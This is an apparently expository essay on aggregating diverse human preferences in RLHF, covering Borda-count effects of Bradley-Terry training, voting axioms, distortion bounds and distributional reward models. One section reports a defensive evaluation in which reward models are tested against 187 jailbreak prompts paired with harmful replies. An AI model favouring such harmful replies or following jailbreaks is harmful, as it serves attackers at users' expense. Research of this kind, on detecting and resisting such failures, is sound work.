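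A reward model with two reward functions, weighted 0.6 and 0.4, would match the recorded choices in any of these populations, even though only one of them contains two opposed points of view. Saravanan and colleagues also prove that if two populations produce the same anonymous choices but have different correct actions, any rule based on those choices must pick the wrong action at least half the time in one of them. The rule receives the same data in both cases, so a better algorithm or a larger dataset won't help.

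Developers are often in this position. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the datasets available for analysis typically contain prompts, replies and labels, but don't reliably include rater IDs. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, note that major public preference datasets have either one rater per item or a single merged label. Rater IDs alone would not be enough. If Tom judges many pairs but sees each only once, a developer must still assume that his choices on different pairs reflect the same taste.

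### Asking twice and allowing "no preference"

One remedy is to put the same pair to the same person again. Write a choice of $A$ as $+1$ and a choice of $B$ as $-1$. The product of two choices is 1 when they match and $-1$ when they don't, so for any two choices $U$ and $V$,

$$P(U \ne V) = \frac{1 - \mathbb{E}[UV]}{2}.$$

If the choices come from two different people picked at random, they are independent and each averages $\mu$. The product therefore averages $\mu^2$, and the rate of disagreement is

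$$D_{\text{diff}} = \frac{1-\mu^2}{2}.$$

If both choices come from one person of type $z$, each averages $m(z)$, and their product averages $m(z)^2$. Across the population that comes to $\mu^2 + \tau$, which gives

$$D_{\text{same}} = \frac{1-\mu^2-\tau}{2}.$$

Subtracting the second from the first leaves $\tau/2$, so

$$\tau = 2\,(D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}}).$$

Persistent disagreement, $\tau$, is twice the difference between how often two random people disagree and how often one person gives different answers when asked twice. In a large population that splits 60/40, two random people disagree 48% of the time. If everyone gives the same answer when asked again, $\tau = 2 \times 0.48 = 0.96$. If all the variation is noise, people disagree with themselves as often as with each other, and $\tau = 0$.

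The other remedy is to offer "no preference" as an answer. The share of people who take it is $\alpha$, and the share choosing $A$ minus the share choosing $B$ is still $\mu$. Each remedy misses something that the other reveals, as three populations with the same 60/40 split show:

| Population | Different people disagree | Same person disagrees on repeat | Takes "no preference" | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
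| All alike, each picks short 60% of the time | 48% | 48% | 0% | 0 |
| 60% always pick short, 40% always pick long | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0.96 |
| 80% indifferent, 20% always pick short | 48% | 40% | 80% | 0.16 |

The disagreement rates in the table are for forced choices. A developer who added a "no preference" option but did not repeat comparisons could not tell the first population from the second. Repeating comparisons would distinguish those two populations, but not wavering from indifference. For example, a population of identical people who have no preference 80% of the time and otherwise prefer the short reply would match the first row on every forced-choice measure.

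Tastes can differ greatly without producing a large $\tau$. Suppose the six pick short 73% of the time and the four pick long 95% of the time, as Gölz and colleagues assume. Two different people then disagree about 50% of the time, and one person asked twice gives different answers about 27% of the time, so $\tau$ is roughly 0.45. That is about half what it would be if people with the same tastes chose reliably.

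Few studies have the same person judge the same pair of replies twice, and those that do are small. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember their users, brought ten participants back after three days to judge the same replies with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same reply both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% where the first preference had been strong and 59% where it had been slight. Participants judged answers to their own past questions, so no two people judged the same pair, and $D_{\text{diff}}$ can't be calculated. The result still suggests an upper limit on $\tau$. On average, forced choices by different people can disagree at most half the time, so if people contradicted themselves 32% of the time, $\tau$ could average no more than 0.36.

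The evidence on ties is somewhat better. In the same study, raters judged pairs "about the same" in 148 of 821 judgments (18%), even though the researchers had picked pairs with substantial differences. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared two groups of raters who could answer "same" on 209 pairs of replies. The groups agreed 70% of the time and gave opposite verdicts only 4.5% of the time. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had people compare research ideas and found that two raters gave the same verdict 44% of the time and contradicted each other only 10% of the time. In the other 46%, one rater called a tie and the other did not. If raters who called a tie had been forced to choose and had picked at random, the raters would have appeared to contradict each other at least 33% of the time. Some of the apparent conflict in forced-choice data may therefore be indifference.

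Both remedies rely on assumptions that raters can violate. Someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which inflates $\tau$, while someone whose taste has changed lowers it. Indifferent raters also may not choose like a fair coin, as Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge. If they tend to click on the longer reply, a forced choice gets even the average direction wrong. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* provides evidence that unreliable answers are skewed in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale.

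### Denoise, personalize or ask

Saravanan and colleagues turn the two measurements into a rule. If $\alpha$ is above a chosen threshold, the developer should ask further questions or hold off on learning a preference. If $\alpha$ is low and $\tau$ is high, the system should personalize. If both are low, the developer can denoise, which means averaging the choices into a single score.

With both thresholds at 0.15, the value used in the paper's experiments, the rule would denoise the first population in the table and personalize for the second. The third population's $\tau$ of 0.16 is also above the threshold, but the rule checks $\alpha$ first, so it would ask more. Asking makes sense because "no preference" can mean several things. People who find two replies equally good will be content with either, but people who can't compare them, or who object to both, may need something else.

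All the tests of this rule used synthetic data. The artificial raters followed the same assumptions as the proofs, with a clear gap between the cases. For each pair, the rule received 512 anonymous choices, between 2 and 64 repeats, and an equal number of answers with the option to abstain. Anonymous choices alone did little better than guessing. Repeats identified the cases that call for personalizing but didn't distinguish the other two, while the option to abstain identified only the cases that call for asking. Only the combination reliably identified all three. These results confirm the algebra, but they don't show how often real preference data falls into each case.

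Another obstacle is the number of judgments required. For a single pair as close to the thresholds as the simulated ones, the paper's guarantee of 95% reliability requires about 9,000 repeated judgments and 36,000 anonymous ones. This is a worst-case bound, and the simulations needed far fewer, but MultiPref has only four raters per pair. Averaging over many pairs of one kind, such as those that differ mainly in length, would be more realistic. The formula for $\tau$ still holds for averages, so a few hundred repeated judgments could indicate whether disagreements about length tend to persist.

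We could estimate $\tau$ precisely and still not know whether the disagreement deserves respect. Saravanan and colleagues say that persistent disagreement may be a difference in values or a lasting nuisance, such as two readings of the instructions. If Ida never notices that the short reply gives the wrong dose of a medicine, she will choose it every time, and her choices will raise $\tau$ just as a settled preference for brevity would.

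Xu and colleagues make the strongest case for preserving variation, which they consider an end in itself (the *Selbstzweck* of their title) because it reflects the plurality of human values. They exclude labels that result from carelessness, misunderstood instructions or a faulty interface, but concede that these are hard to distinguish from legitimate variation in practice. Developers can catch careless raters by repeating questions, but a rater who consistently misunderstands the instructions will give consistent answers. Developers can find these raters by asking them to explain their choices.

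## How a single score settles disagreement

A developer who fits one score to everyone's choices settles the dispute between Ida and Tom, whether or not anyone meant to. In the running example, the short reply scores higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, even though the long reply has twice the average reward (1.2 against 0.6). This result follows from a voting rule built into the training loss.

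### Borda count in the training loss

Siththaranjan and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024, prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks replies by Borda count. Write $P(y \succ z)$ for the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$. With $n$ replies to a prompt, the Borda count of $y$ is

$$\mathrm{BC}(y) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z).$$

Suppose the developer has unlimited comparisons, with every pair compared equally often, and the model can give each reply any score. The theorem states that the fitted scores $\hat r$ then satisfy

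$$\hat r(y) > \hat r(y') \iff \mathrm{BC}(y) > \mathrm{BC}(y').$$

The proof is short. At the minimum of the loss, its derivative with respect to each score is zero, which gives

$$\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma\big(\hat r(y) - \hat r(z)\big) = \sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z).$$

The left side adds up the win rates that the fitted model predicts for $y$, and the right side adds up the real ones. The fitted model therefore gets each reply's overall win rate right, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. Adding 1/2 to both sides, for a comparison of $y$ with itself, makes the left side the same increasing function of the score for every reply, so a reply with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

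*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also uses this equation. Shirali and colleagues show that the higher a reply's Borda count, the more DPO raises its probability relative to the starting model.

If people choose reliably, a reply's Borda count depends only on how many other replies each person ranks below it, so a mild preference counts as much as a strong one. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical company whose assistant helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which replies are more helpful. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. A reward model trained on their choices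 scores that information lower, so the assistant mentions the grant less often. Most users gain a little, while the students who needed the grant to afford college lose a great deal. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that if strong preferences were given more weight, a small group with extreme tastes could decide what everyone gets.

Each person's reward for a reply can be split into the average reward for that reply and a personal deviation from it. Borda count orders replies by average reward if the deviations for different replies are independent and follow the same distribution. The difference between two deviations must also be as likely to be positive as negative, and it must sometimes be close to zero. Ordinary rating noise meets these conditions, but the ten users' deviations don't. Their deviations are +0.4 or −0.6 for the short reply and −1.2 or +1.8 for the long one, so the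 distributions differ. The deviations also aren't independent, because every user who is above average on one reply is below average on the other.

The two rules can rank replies differently even when the majority in every pair prefers the reply with the higher average. In an example from the paper's appendix, 60% of people value reply $A$ at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Reply $B$ is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the others, and everyone values reply $C$ at 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and majorities prefer $A$ to $B$, $A$ to $C$ and $B$ to $C$. But $A$ wins 60% of its comparisons, while $B$ wins 65% because 90% of people prefer it to $C$, so $B$ gets the highest score.

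### Why comparisons cannot reveal the average

Anonymous comparisons don't determine the average value people place on a reply, so a better algorithm would not solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations in which everyone values reply $A$ at 0. In the first, half the people value reply $B$ at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In the second, half value $B$ at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. Both populations split evenly between $A$ and $B$, so an algorithm that sees only the choices must return the same ranking for both, and that ranking will be wrong for at least one of them.

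That proof assumes reliable choosers, but Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any continuous model of choice by adding indifferent people. The result therefore holds for noisy choices too, even though people stick to strong preferences more consistently than to weak ones. If we multiply the ten users' rewards by 100 and add 990 people who value both replies at 0, the averages are still 0.6 and 1.2, but the short reply now wins 50.1% of comparisons. A population with the opposite averages would also end up close to 50%. With larger multipliers, the two populations become impossible to tell apart in a dataset of any fixed size.

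The developer therefore needs more than one choice from each person, or some other evidence of how strong each preference is. According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the mix of user types under mild structural conditions. The time a rater takes to decide also gives some information about how strong the preference is.

Shirali and colleagues found a neater method for data in which every type of user labels every pair. Let $\Delta_u$ be user $u$'s reward for $A$ minus their reward for $B$. If users follow the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that all of them pick $A$ rather than all picking $B$ are

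$$\prod_u \frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)} = \exp\Big(\sum_u \Delta_u\Big).$$

A score fitted only to the unanimous cases therefore recovers the sum of everyone's rewards, and dividing by the number of users gives the average. For the ten users, the sum for short minus long is $6 \times 1 - 4 \times 3 = -6$, so a unanimous round is about 400 times as likely to favor the long reply as the short one. But only about three rounds in 10,000 would be unanimous, and users who always chose the reply they preferred would never produce one. When a method trains the policy directly on such labels and there are more than three types of user, any loss that reliably finds the best policy for the average reward must discard every pair on which the types disagree.

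The researchers tested the method on Llama-3-8B, an open language model, with three simulated types of user who preferred responses of different lengths. A standard reward model matched the true average on 89.6% of test pairs, compared with 93.9% for one trained on unanimous labels.

### The influence of the other replies

A reply's Borda count depends on which other replies are ranked with it. Suppose the developer adds a padded copy of the long reply, with a rambling last paragraph, and all ten users like it slightly less than the original. The six users now rank the replies short, long, padded, and the other four rank them long, padded, short.

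| Reply | Beats short | Beats long | Beats padded | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Long | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Padded | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The long reply now has the highest Borda count, and its fitted score is about 0.3 above the short reply's, although nobody has changed their mind about either. The new ranking happens to match the ranking by average reward, but adding a padded copy of the short reply would have favored the short reply instead.

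The six could return the short reply to first place by lying. If they claim to prefer the padded copy to the original, the long reply's Borda count falls to 40%, the padded copy's rises to 50%, and the short reply leads with 60%. Voting theorists have long known that voters can gain by lying under Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have the same incentive when their choices train a reward model. Asking for numerical ratings would not remove the incentive, since raters who want more influence can exaggerate.

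How often each reply appears in the data also affects which reply scores higher. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally common types of user disagree about two replies, and a third reply is neither type's favorite. Raising the third reply's share of the sampled replies from 2% to 4% reverses which of the other two scores higher. More data would not help, because the example already assumes unlimited comparisons.

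Language models make this problem worse by producing many versions of the same answer. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that most research on voting and alignment treats replies as unstructured alternatives, like names on a ballot. A method by Procaccia and colleagues, described in the survey by Halpern and colleagues, is an exception. It weights each reply by the share of the space of possible replies that lies closest to it, so near-duplicates split the weight. Adding a near-duplicate then hardly changes the scores, provided that win rates change gradually as the text changes. The padded copy breaks that condition because it always loses to a nearly identical text. The developer also has to decide how to measure similarity.

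This also means that compromises do well. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally common types of reader who want summaries of different lengths. The first type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values the short one at 4, the medium one at 1 and the long one at 0. The third values the medium one at 1 and the others at 0. The short and long summaries each average 1.33, and the medium one averages 1. Yet the medium summary has the highest Borda count, about 0.502 against 0.499 for each of the others (counting a comparison with itself as a tie), although nobody strongly favors it. The margin is tiny only because the example assumes noisy choices. If readers always chose the summary they valued more, the medium one would win two-thirds of its comparisons with the others, and the others would each win about 42% of theirs.

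The paper calls this effect "mediocrity promotion", but the medium summary is the only one that no type of reader values at 0.

Shirali and colleagues used Pew Research Center opinion surveys to test whether this happens outside invented examples. One question asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and people who lean to neither party from how often each group chose each answer. Borda count put "not too likely" first, although every group ranked it second or third. Average reward put "not at all likely" first, which was the Republicans' top choice. Moving 20% of the sampling probability between answers was enough to change the Borda winner.

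Across 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, a change in sampling could alter the Borda ranking of the answers for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. Such reversals are not typical, and the paper reports that Borda count and average reward agreed on most questions, possibly because the parties often answered alike. Survey answers are also an imperfect stand-in for chatbot replies, because someone who says they won't buy an electric car is describing themselves, not choosing an answer for everyone to receive.

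### The average or the worst-off

If Borda count has these defects, the developer needs another way to combine people's rewards. Shirali and colleagues argue that it must be a weighted average. Comparisons reveal only the differences between the rewards a user assigns to replies, so adding a constant to all of one user's rewards should not change how the combined rewards rank the replies. The effect of a change in someone's reward therefore cannot depend on its starting value. Under mild conditions, such as continuity, the only functions with that property are weighted sums plus a constant. Shirali and colleagues then choose equal weights, because unequal ones would need a strong justification.

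The argument rules out maximin, which judges a policy by the group it serves worst:

$$\max_\pi \min_u \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y,u)\big].$$

Chakraborty and colleagues adopted this goal in their 2024 method, MaxMin-RLHF, because they were concerned that standard training follows the majority and ignores minorities. In the running example, each reply is worth 0 to somebody, so the replies tie under maximin. If we add 1 to both of the minority's scores, the short reply wins, because its lowest value is now 1 while the long reply's is still 0. If we add 1 to both of the majority's scores instead, the long reply wins. We could not determine from any comparison which set of numbers is right.

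Supporters of maximin can reply that the constants need not be arbitrary. If users also rated a common baseline, such as getting no answer at all, the developer could set that baseline to zero for everyone and compare levels of satisfaction across users. Average reward also requires an assumption, that one user's gap of 1 equals another's. The Bradley-Terry model supplies a unit by measuring each user's gaps against the noise in that user's choices. But if users choose reliably, as the ten do, we can multiply Tom's scores by any positive number without contradicting his choices, so the average is as arbitrary as the minimum. Adding constants to users' scores doesn't change the Borda count, but the theorem doesn't rule this method out only because a reply's score depends partly on which other replies it is compared with.

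So the theorem shows what anonymous constants rule out, but choosing between the average and the minimum remains an ethical question. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of rule a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. Maximin protects the low-income students in the Pell Grant example, but it ignores group size, so one user in a million with unusual tastes could determine what everyone receives.

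Less extreme rules also need more information than single comparisons provide. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues compare a reply worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but a rule that multiplies people's rewards ranks the first reply higher. The developer cannot apply this rule to single comparisons, because indifference and an even split between strong opposing preferences look the same in them.

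### Voting axioms

Instead of comparing rewards, voting theorists often judge a rule by axioms, which are conditions that a reasonable rule should satisfy. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of them to reward models. Pareto optimality requires that $A$ rank above $B$ if every person prefers $A$ to $B$. Pairwise majority consistency requires the rule to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if one exists and the reward model can express it.

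Like Borda count, Bradley-Terry training satisfies Pareto optimality when the model can give each reply any score. But it violates majority consistency in the padded-copy example, where the long reply gets the highest score even though majorities prefer the short reply to both the long and padded ones, and the long reply to the padded one.

Real reward models calculate all their scores from shared parameters, which causes further failures. Ge and colleagues study the linear case, where a fixed vector of features $\phi(y)$ describes each reply and training chooses only the weights $\theta$ in

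$$r_\theta(y) = \langle \theta, \phi(y) \rangle.$$

Their theorem covers training that minimizes a loss $\ell\big(r_\theta(\text{loser}) - r_\theta(\text{winner})\big)$ summed over everyone's comparisons. The loss must be able to fall below $\ell(0)$, and it must be either strictly convex or both convex and nondecreasing. The Bradley-Terry loss meets these conditions. Every such method violates both axioms for some set of replies and voters, even when every voter ranks all the replies.

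The counterexample has six replies in three pairs, and the two replies in each pair have almost the same features. Everyone prefers $c'$ to $c$, the other reply in its pair, but because they are so similar, ranking them in the wrong order adds very little to the loss. The other comparisons, between replies that differ much more, determine $\theta$, and the resulting $\theta$ ranks $c$ above $c'$.

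It is uncertain how far this applies to deployed systems. Developers often train the features along with the final layer. Halpern and colleagues call the linear model a convenient special case in their survey, though they add that Hollender and Kraiczy have extended the failure to richer models.

Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that satisfies both axioms. It builds on the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many others they beat by majority vote. The new rule fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the reply with the highest Copeland score among those the linear model can place next without contradicting a unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) introduced an algorithm that violates the two axioms less often than linear Bradley-Terry training and works on synthetic and real preference data.

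These results don't support average reward, however. In the running example, majority consistency requires the short reply, however mild the preference of the six.

### How much average reward a method can lose

Gölz and colleagues take average reward as the goal and calculate how badly a method can miss it. They define distortion as the best achievable average reward divided by the average the method achieves, in the worst case. Each user's rewards $u(y)$ lie between 0 and 1, and the user prefers $A$ to $B$ with probability $\sigma\big(\eta\,[u(A) - u(B)]\big)$, so a higher $\eta$ means more reliable choices. If each user supplies one comparison and there are many replies, no method can guarantee a distortion below

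$$D(\eta) = \frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}.$$

When $\eta = 5$, a user picks a reply worth 1 over one worth 0 about 99% of the time, and $D$ is about 2.5. The proof of the bound uses a population in which a small minority values one special reply at 1 and the rest at 0. The majority values the special reply at 0 and all the others at a tiny amount. The minority is sized so that users split 50/50 on every pair of replies. The special reply has by far the highest average value, but nothing in the data identifies it.

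If nothing keeps the policy close to the starting model, RLHF always ends up giving the Borda winner. Its distortion is then at most $D^2$, or about 6.4 when $\eta = 5$. For large $\eta$, its distortion is at least roughly $\eta$, twice the unavoidable minimum. Nash learning from human feedback achieves a distortion of exactly $D$. It uses the win rates directly instead of converting them to scores, and looks for the policy whose worst-case chance of being preferred to a rival policy is highest.

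The gap between Nash learning and RLHF grows when the policy has to stay near the starting model. The guarantee for Nash learning remains $D$, while the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in $\eta$. In the paper's example, one very common reply appears in most of the comparisons, so training scores two rarer replies mainly by how they fare against it. A tiny group that loves one of the rare replies can push its score above the other's, even though the other has a far higher average. If the starting model almost never writes the common reply, the trained policy must choose between the rare ones, and it picks the one with the lower average. The paper leaves open whether distortion this large can occur when the compared replies come from the starting model itself.

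These are worst-case guarantees, so a method with a better guarantee does not always give a better result. With the ten reliable users and two replies, Nash learning gives everyone the short reply, as Borda count does, and gets half the achievable average. If the four valued the long reply at 300 instead of 3, both methods would still choose the short one, for an average of 0.6 out of a possible 120.

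### Merging ratings before training

Many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair before they fit any scores. Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule. In the padded-copy example, the short reply would then win both contests and come first. With only the original two replies, the majority label makes a 60/40 split look unanimous, so the gap between their scores keeps growing past 0.41 until regularization or the end of training stops it. Soft labels, which record the share of raters who chose each reply, preserve the split.

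In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (AAAI 2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested how such decisions change a trained model. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five replies for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. The prompts all concerned gender, and the replies came from a model without safety filtering. People rating the same reply gave different scores about 85% of the time. Men rated replies 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

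The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models, varying one decision at a time.

| Decision | Comparison | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' politics | Liberal rather than conservative | 5.0 points better on emotional awareness |
| Raters' ethnicity | White rather than Black | 4.7 points better on emotional awareness |
| Raters' gender | Female rather than male | 3.4 points better on toxicity |
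| Rating scale | Five points rather than two | About 22% more reduction in toxicity |
| Disagreement | Every rating rather than the majority's | About 53% more reduction in toxicity |
| Training method | DPO rather than GRPO, a reinforcement learning method | About 8 times the effect on toxicity and 3 times on emotional awareness |

How developers process ratings can therefore matter at least as much as whose ratings they collect. But GPT-4o-mini judged which outputs were better, and it agreed with human experts 85% of the time. The study did not test whether each group preferred the model trained on its own feedback. Keeping every rating also produces more training examples than keeping one merged label per reply, which may explain part of the 53%. Agreement on toxicity within each demographic group was only 0.33 to 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement,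 so a model trained on one group's ratings still merges many opinions.

### When one score is enough

An assistant that cannot tell its users apart needs only one score per reply. Whatever policy $\pi$ it follows, everyone who asks the same question faces the same mix of replies, and so

$$\mathbb{E}_u\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y,u)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\bar r(x,y)\big], \qquad \bar r(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_u\big[r(x,y,u)\big].$$

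A developer who wants the highest average reward needs to give the assistant only $\bar r$. But $\bar r$ is hard to learn because ordinary training produces Borda scores instead. Shirali and colleagues suggest training a separate reward model for each type of user, averaging their scores, and using the averages to relabel the comparisons before standard training. This requires more computation and information about the raters, but the finished assistant doesn't need any information about its users.

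One score also makes sense where people should get the same answer whatever they prefer. Shirali and colleagues mention truth and safety as cases where a shared standard may matter more than individual taste. For example, someone who would rather hear that Jacob Zuma is still president of South Africa should get the same answer as everyone else. Halpern and colleagues warn in their survey that personalization can also narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing beliefs.

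But a score learned from pooled choices may not protect the people a reply would harm. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of users value one reply at 1 and a blander one at 0.5, while the other 10% find the first reply offensive and value it at −10. The offensive reply wins 56% of comparisons and gets the higher score. Ranking by average reward would put it second, at −0.1 against 0.5. But if the minority valued it at −3, it would average 0.6 and win under that rule too. If harm to a few people should count no matter how many others enjoy the reply, developers need to write that standard down and have raters apply it, because neither rule for combining preferences guarantees it.

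## Predicting a spread of scores for each reply

A reward model that gives each reply a single score, when fitted to a 60/40 split, scores the short reply 0.41 higher. It would do the same if all ten users found the replies nearly equal and chose almost at random. A distributional reward model gives each reply a range of possible scores, so it can, in principle, represent the two cases differently.

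### Learning a spread from comparisons

Siththaranjan and colleagues train such models on ordinary pairwise comparisons and call the method distributional preference learning. Their mean-and-variance version outputs two numbers for each reply, a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which define a normal (bell-shaped) curve of scores. To predict a comparison, we draw one score from each reply's curve and let the higher draw win. The chance that $A$ beats $B$ is then

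$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The loss for a comparison that $A$ won is minus the logarithm of this probability.

Wide curves pull the predicted win rate toward 50%. That lowers the loss when raters contradict each other and raises it when they agree, so training tends to widen the curves of contested replies. Identifying a wide curve requires comparisons with several other replies, because two narrow curves with close means fit a 60/40 split on a single pair as well as two wide curves with distant means. If a reply wins about half the time against both weak and strong replies, a wide curve fits those results better than a narrow one.

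This model always predicts that a majority prefers the reply with the higher mean, because $\Phi(z)$ is above one half only when $z$ is positive. In the running example, the long reply has the higher average reward, but six of the ten users prefer the short one. To fit their choices, the model has to give the short reply the higher mean, so the means it learns are not average rewards.

The categorical version replaces the curve with a fixed list of evenly spaced scores $u_1 < \dots < u_n$ and learns a probability for each. Siththaranjan and colleagues used ten scores between 0 and 1. The loss again compares a draw from each reply, and a tie counts as half a win:

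$$-\log \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p(u_i \mid A)\, p(u_j \mid B)\, w_{ij}, \qquad w_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & u_i > u_j \\ \tfrac12 & u_i = u_j \\ 0 & u_i < u_j. \end{cases}$$

In a test with invented data, every item below 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 had the same value for everyone, while each item above 0.8 was worth double to half the population and nothing to the rest. The trained models correctly gave wide spreads to the items above 0.8.

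### How much the text explains

The spreads also yield a measure of how much hidden context affects a whole dataset. Siththaranjan and colleagues adapt $r^2$, which statisticians use to report how much of the variation in an outcome a model accounts for:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2(a)]},$$

where $a$ is a randomly chosen prompt and reply. The numerator is the variation between replies, and the extra term in the denominator is the average variation within a reply's own spread. With the true values in the running example, the two means are 0.6 and 1.2, so their variance is 0.09. The spreads have variances of 0.24 and 2.16, or 1.2 on average. That makes $r^2$ about 0.07, so nearly all the variation comes from who is reading.

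Siththaranjan and colleagues tried the measure on HH-RLHF, the public release of Anthropic's early preference data. Raters chose the more helpful reply in some pairs and the less harmful reply in the others. A model trained on the combined data isn't shown which criterion the raters used, so the criterion is hidden context. In the original data, however, the model could infer the criterion from the prompt, because the harmlessness data consisted mostly of requests meant to elicit bad behavior. The researchers therefore chose half the dataset at random and had GPT-3.5 relabel it by the opposite criterion.

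The mean-and-variance model had an $r^2$ of 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the mixture. The categorical model's values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both models therefore detected the conflict that the researchers had introduced. But an $r^2$ of 0.53 came from the mixture in one model and from a single criterion in the other, so no fixed cutoff can show that a dataset contains hidden context. The categorical model's values may be lower partly because its training included a small bonus for spreading out the probabilities.

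Next, the researchers tested whether the spreads could help against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. They collected 187 such prompts, each with one safe and one harmful reply, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful reply higher. They also measured how often each model agreed with human raters about which of two replies to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

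| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers harmful reply | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by low quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
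| Categorical, ranked by low quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a spread did not help by itself. When replies were ranked by their mean scores, the distributional models preferred the harmful reply more often than the standard model did. The improvement came from ranking replies by their 0.01 quantile, the score that a reply has only a 1% chance of falling below. A reply that explains how to cut down a stop sign pleases a rater judging helpfulness but not one judging harmlessness, so its spread is wide and its 0.01 quantile is low. With the categorical model, ranking by this quantile cut the failures from 60 of the 187 pairs to 25 without changing helpfulness accuracy. The standard model trained on both kinds of label failed on 47 pairs, though its helpfulness accuracy was two points higher. The researchers did not train an assistant on these scores.

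Ranking by a very low quantile is close to the maximin rule, which ranks replies by their value to the people they serve worst. This works well when a reply might injure someone, but less well for matters of taste. Suppose we add a bland reply that all ten users value at 0.2. Its low quantile is 0.2, while that of both the short and long replies is 0, so everyone would get the bland reply even though nobody likes it best.

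### Detecting contested pairs

The conflict in the HH-RLHF test was partly artificial. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues looked for real disagreement in the separate ratings from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, and set aside about 500 pairs from each dataset for testing.

They first measured how strongly a standard Bradley-Terry model favored one reply, using the average win probability of the reply it scored higher. When the model was trained on majority labels from MultiPref, this average was 0.786 on pairs where no rater rejected the majority's choice and 0.798 on contested pairs. Training on every rater's label lowered both averages about equally, to 0.669 and 0.663. On HelpSteer2, the average was slightly lower on contested pairs (0.722) than on uncontested ones (0.751).

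Zhang and colleagues next tested whether a model's output could identify the contested pairs. They used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair gets a higher "contested" rating than a randomly chosen uncontested one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. For the standard models, they treated a small gap between the two replies' scores as a sign of disagreement. This gave an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing.

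Their own mean-and-variance model learned from all the answers raters gave. If the scores drawn for two replies differed by less than 0.5, that counted as a tie. A difference from 0.5 to 1.5 counted as a slight preference, and a larger one as a significant preference. Training matched the predicted share of each answer to its actual share among raters. The researchers flagged a pair as contested when the spreads were wide compared with the gap between the means. They also trained a classifier on HelpSteer2 to predict how many raters would give a reply each score from 1 to 5.

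| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, matched to all answers | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classifier of 1-to-5 ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

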